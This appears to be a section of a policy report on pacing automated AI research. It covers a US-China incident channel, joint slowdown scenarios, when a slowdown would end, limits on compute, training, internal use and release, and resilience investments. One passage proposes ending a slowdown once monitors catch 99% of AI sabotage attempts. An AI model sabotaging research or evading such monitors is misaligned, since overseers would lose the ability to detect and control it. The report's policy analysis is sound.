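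In September 2026 the US and China began to prepare for AI emergencies, but not for a slowdown. Before President Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents that could affect national security. SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) also reports that Trump had resisted calls to slow down because he thought doing so would help China catch up.

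On September 25 the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Both governments planned the next exchange for November, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Officials had also discussed sharing early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit between the two countries ended without a formal AI agreement.

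An incident channel could speed up the response to a cross-border attack by AI agents, but neither country would learn from it how quickly the other was developing AI. IFP wants the dialogue to go further and produce common guidelines on automated research, along with plans for verification. There is some basis for this, since companies from both countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024.

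*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, describes a more ambitious course in which the US and China slow down together. Mowshowitz reports that Kokotajlo became substantially more optimistic about the world's choices after the employees' letter appeared. Kokotajlo stressed that his probabilities were guesses and that they also reflected other evidence from the previous two months.

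A joint slowdown is attractive to the US because it would preserve the American lead over China, which IFP estimates at about eight months. If only American companies went at half speed, the lead would be gone in 16 months. If both countries' companies did, the US would stay ahead by the same amount of progress, and China would need 16 months instead of eight to make that much progress. Even if China secretly returned to full speed and the US took six months to notice, the lead would shrink only to five months.

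The American lead makes the agreement less attractive to China, which would be accepting second place for as long as the agreement lasted. China would need another reason to sign, such as access to chips, a share of the benefits, or fear of losing control of its own models. IFP wants to extend the American lead to more than two years, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. A longer lead would give the US more time to slow down safely, but it might also convince Chinese leaders that American proposals to pace AI development are meant to keep China behind.

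### How a slowdown would end

One of the letter's signers, who works at OpenAI and posts as viemccoy, worried about "endless unachievable gates to proceed". People who fear a permanent ban are more likely to accept a slowdown if they know in advance how it will end. People who fear AI more than a ban want assurance that the slowdown won't end merely because companies are impatient.

A government could set a date for the slowdown to end. Everyone would know the rule, but the date might arrive before the safety work was finished. The government could instead end the slowdown when a condition is met, such as a monitor catching 99% of sabotage attempts in outside tests. Companies would then have a reason to do the work quickly, but they would also want an easy test, and nobody knows whether the condition is achievable. Under a mixed rule, the slowdown could expire after six months unless an agency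 showed that companies had not met the condition, and each extension would require a new public decision.

As of early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any rule of this kind. Pachocki's safety milestone was only a suggestion, and Anthropic's plan to resume pretraining in January leaves the decision to Amodei. IFP's plan specifies what companies should work on during a slowdown. It also implies that better safety would allow automated research to continue, but it sets no test for this.

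A slowdown would also get harder to enforce the longer it lasted. IFP estimates that the computing power needed to train a given model may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in a year and 1,000 in two, and inspectors would have much more trouble finding a hidden data centre with 1,000 chips. The fall would probably slow if the agreement also restricted AI research, but people could still discover better methods on small computers. A slowdown would therefore have to achieve its purpose within a limited time. If it ended too suddenly, companies could start using all the methods they had saved up at once.

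### Where a limit could act

Governments could intervene at four points between buying chips and selling a model. The table compares them.

| What the limit acts on | What a government must check | Main weakness | In place in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for research | where the chips are and what they are doing | better methods do more with the same chips | limits on chip sales to China, but none on American companies' research |
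| Training runs | size and expected result of a run before it starts | companies can keep improving models they already have | safety frameworks under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but no cap |
| Internal use | what models are doing inside the company | older models can continue the research | Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait |
| Release | the finished model | a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one | voluntary US tests, the EU's power to withdraw a model |

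Governments have the most power when a company releases a model, but they can do least about automated research at that point, because the company may already have been using the model in its own research for months. The US government can get access to new models up to 30 days early, but the framework for this is voluntary, as Goryachev notes.

Restricting only the release of models could worsen the concentration of power that IFP warns about. Suppose a government delays every release by six months, but companies keep using their newest models internally. The public then sees older models, outside evaluators have less to test, and the companies' private advantage grows.

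Limits on internal use act directly on the feedback loop, but a government can enforce them only with people or reliable monitors inside the company. Limits on computing power are easier to verify and affect all research that needs many chips, but they have to become stricter as methods improve. A government could begin with a chip limit and add rules on internal use once it had trained inspectors. It could also keep release controls for particular dangers such as cyberattacks.

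### The case against slowing down

The most obvious drawback of a slowdown is losing the benefits of better AI. IFP mentions faster economic growth and new cures for diseases, and argues that a slowdown need not delay these much if chips move from AI research to useful applications. But medical researchers may most need a stronger general model, and no rule can cleanly separate the research that makes AI dangerous from the research that makes it useful. A slowdown would therefore still lose some benefits, and more of them the longer it lasted.

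Trump's objection about China is serious as long as the US would slow down alone. IFP estimates that stricter chip controls could raise the American advantage in computing power from about tenfold to well over a hundredfold and add several months to the US lead. Preventing Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs might add seven more months, according to an industry estimate. Congress had not yet adopted the stricter controls IFP wanted, but the law firm Morrison Foerster reports that a rule in force since November 19 restricts one source of computing power for Chinese companies, American chips in foreign data centres.

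The seven-month figure also suggests a partial answer to Trump. If Chinese companies depend that much on copying, a slower American frontier would give them less to copy, and they would take longer than the 16 months in the example to catch up. This would not apply to a company or state that stole a model's weights, and IFP says that AI companies can't currently prevent well-resourced states from stealing them. Better security therefore has to come before or alongside any long slowdown.

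A slowdown could also protect the companies that are already ahead, and how much depends on the rule. Suppose one company has a million chips and another has 200,000. If each may use 15% of its chips to make models more capable, as in Larsen and Dean's proposal, the larger company keeps its fivefold advantage. If each may use at most 100,000, they have the same number of chips for research. The larger company would prefer the first rule, so legislators should be wary of letting it write the law. IFP also wants to avoid any new regulator that might concentrate power in a few companies. But racing can also concentrate power if the first company to automate its research pulls far ahead.

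Some people doubt that AI research will soon be fully automated. Much of it is open-ended, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see AI falling behind on that kind of work. IFP acknowledges that even full automation might only maintain the current pace of progress, because of chip shortages or because improvements get harder to find. An if-then rule addresses much of this objection, since a company has to slow down only if it crosses the threshold. A badly chosen threshold could still force companies to slow down before they need to.

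Doing nothing has political risks too. IFP reports that 14 states were considering statewide bans on new data centres, and that New York had paused permits for the largest ones. Such bans limit computing power whether it would be used for a hospital's AI or an experiment in self-improvement. IFP fears that a frightened public would demand more of them after a serious incident. This is a guess, but the number of proposals makes it reasonable. It also gives people who dislike regulation a reason to help design a narrower rule.

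### Resilience instead of control

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They accept that AI may transform society, but expect changes in people and organisations to determine how fast this happens, so they want institutions to reform while there is time. Resilience doesn't require rivals to trust each other or anyone to predict which company will build a dangerous model. It also protects against models that thieves or foreign companies control, which an American speed limit would not cover.

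IFP agrees that preparing society is valuable but treats it as a complement to pacing. The better prepared society is, the more capable AI can become before a slowdown is necessary. For example, the government would not have needed to restrict Mythos if important software had been secure and defenders could have repaired new flaws quickly. IFP proposes a three-year national programme in which AI finds and repairs flaws in widely used open-source code. Another project would, by 2030, translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents some common security flaws.

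The danger is growing faster than these projects can be finished. In August, IFP estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to use a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, which left about four months to prepare. It also estimated that AI's cyber abilities double every five months. At that rate, they would double about seven times during a three-year programme. Some repairs would be ready much earlier and AI would speed up the work, but defenders who start now can't rely on finishing before attackers have much better tools.

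Biological attacks are harder still to defend against. IFP thinks AI helps the attackers more than the defenders, because attackers mainly lack knowledge, while defenders also need factories, equipment and clean air in buildings. It recommends spending $80 million a year on a system to detect new pathogens in wastewater, clinics and travellers, and also recommends larger reserves of respirators and medicines. These would help against natural pandemics too, so they are worth building whatever happens to AI. But factories take time to build even with better AI models, and a slowdown would give such defences more time to catch up. Under IFP's version of pacing, some of the chips and staff that companies moved out of AI research would help build these defences.
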